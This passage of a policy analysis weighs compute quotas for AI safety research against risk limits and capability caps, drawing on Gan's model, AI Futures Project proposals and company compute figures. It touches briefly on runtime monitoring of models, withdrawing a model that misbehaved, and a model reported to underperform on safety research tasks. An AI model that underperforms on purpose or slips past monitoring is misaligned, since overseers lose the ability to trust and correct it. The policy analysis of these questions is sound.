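If the elasticity is low, cutting research compute hardly slows progress, so it costs customers little. The exponent in the last row describes how quickly extra service loses value. With a low exponent, customers who have already given up compute lose a lot from giving up more. (The 64% in the table is capability research's share today, a different quantity from the 63.5% that customers could use later.)

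Gan's main case limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. If the limit is above about 30%, further cuts to customers would do so much harm that capability research should also give up compute, even if customers could later use all its chips.

Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025, which would put the company between the two limits in the first row. Anthropic's share is close to the upper limit, but its accounts don't show whether it is above or below it.

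### Whether the share should stay fixed

Gan's results also support giving safety a larger share of compute early on than later. With a constant share of 14.8%, the assumed catastrophe risk is 58%. For the same loss of service, a company could give safety 25.8% of its compute for the first 30% of the capability scale and 5% after that, which lowers the risk to 52%. Starting high helps because early knowledge protects against all the danger still to come, and because customers give up less when models are weaker and compute is scarcer.

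The AI Futures Project has the opposite concern, that a constant limit on research compute would add most of its extra time at low capability levels. The project would rather have that time later, at higher capability levels, when the danger is greater and models can do more of the safety research.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI makes safety research faster. Gan assumes that capability research becomes ten times as productive by the end of the period while safety research becomes no more productive. Safety compute would be worth more later only if its productivity rose more than about threefold, and even that might not be enough. Nobody has measured this, but it seems unlikely that capability research would gain tenfold and safety research not at all.

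The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer limits on risk to limits on compute. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government could require that risk to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then lower its assessed risk by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved or by choosing a safer design, while a compute quota doesn't reward either step. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers a trigger to a permanent share of compute. If automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk, companies would have incentives to move resources from the most dangerous activities to safety or to wider use of existing AI.

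Both approaches need risk estimates that companies can dispute. The AI Futures Project admits that companies would pressure assessors and that a limit on near-term risk might do little for long-term safety research. A compute quota is a much cruder measure, but it is easier to check and could support research that becomes useful years later.

### Whether safety research lacks compute

A quota helps only if safety researchers can turn more compute into useful results. In Gan's model, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% speeds up learning by only 62%. This result assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and Gan gives no measurement to support that. METR's investigations ran into missing records and redactions more often than a shortage of chips, which suggests that access and staff can matter more than compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team, however, complained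 of having too little compute.

A 25% share of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would have been about $2.2 billion, more than six times the earlier estimate of its spending on safety compute. Anthropic couldn't have hired or trained six times as many safety researchers in that time. If it had donated a tenth of the $2.2 billion to outside groups, they would have received compute worth about three times METR's $71 million fundraising total.

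Automated research is the main proposed solution to the shortage of people, because a company can add agents much faster than it can hire researchers. But Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If models stay weaker at safety work than at capability work, automation will widen the gap between the two unless safety gets a larger share of the chips. This strengthens the case for a quota, but it also means that the reserved compute would accomplish less.

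Some safety work needs a lot of compute regardless of who does it. The AI Futures Project points to monitoring, which can improve with more compute while a model runs. In the earlier example based on OpenAI's figures, monitoring took about 9% of all compute. If monitoring counted towards a 25% quota, it would fill more than a third of the quota without any new research.

### Quotas that buy the wrong work

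Safety research can also make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety would help capability as much as spending an extra 5% on capability research directly. With only 5% left for capability research itself, that would double the effective compute for it. Gan tested reserving fixed shares of compute for safety under 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works. Uncertainty about how much safety research improves capability mattered more than uncertainty about how productive the research was.

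Companies could also meet a quota with work that has little value. At list price, $2.2 billion would pay for more than 10,000 of the 3,000-run tests described earlier. A company could repeat tests whose results it already knew, and an auditor who checked only the purpose of the compute would have to accept them. Publication would expose such waste, and the descriptions of randomly selected projects in Dean and Larsen's disclosures would also help, but neither would stop a company from choosing unambitious projects.

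The AI Futures Project suggests a test period with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%, partly to work out the publication rules. A trial could also show how much useful research the extra compute produces, which has not yet been demonstrated for any of these proposals.

### Giving up compute alone

A company that reserves compute for safety while its rivals don't may fall behind. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* argues that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. If a company raised safety's share of its compute from 4% to 25% and took the whole increase from capability research, which had 66%, Gan's equation suggests that its research would slow by about 17%. If it took the compute from customers instead, research would continue at the same pace, but the company would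 lose some of the revenue that pays for future chips.

Companies sometimes make such sacrifices. In an essay quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that his company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

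ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so US companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than that share suggests. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from US models and methods. If US companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. This is a good argument for a slowdown by all US companies, but a weaker one for a slowdown by a single company with equally advanced rivals at home.

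Common rules would reduce that disadvantage. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that Amodei has called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.

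OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on capability rather than compute, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, companies wouldn't cross a limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, but Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be. A capability limit would avoid the need to sort research jobs and would restrict the leading company first, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone spent the extra time on safety.

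Even a uniform compute rule would affect companies differently. If the elasticity of research pace to compute is 1/2, capping capability research at 15% of compute would slow a company that now spends 66% on it to 48% of its current pace, and one that spends 50% to 55%. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. A cap meets that standard fairly well, since a company that already spends less of its compute on capability research would slow down less.

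Companies may not be free to agree on such rules among themselves. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US antitrust law could treat an agreement to slow development as competitors restricting output or innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so the firm thinks government involvement is important and new legislation may be too. But the White House Accord that six companies signed in September, as Gan points out, sets no amount of compute for safety research and doesn't say who should give it up.
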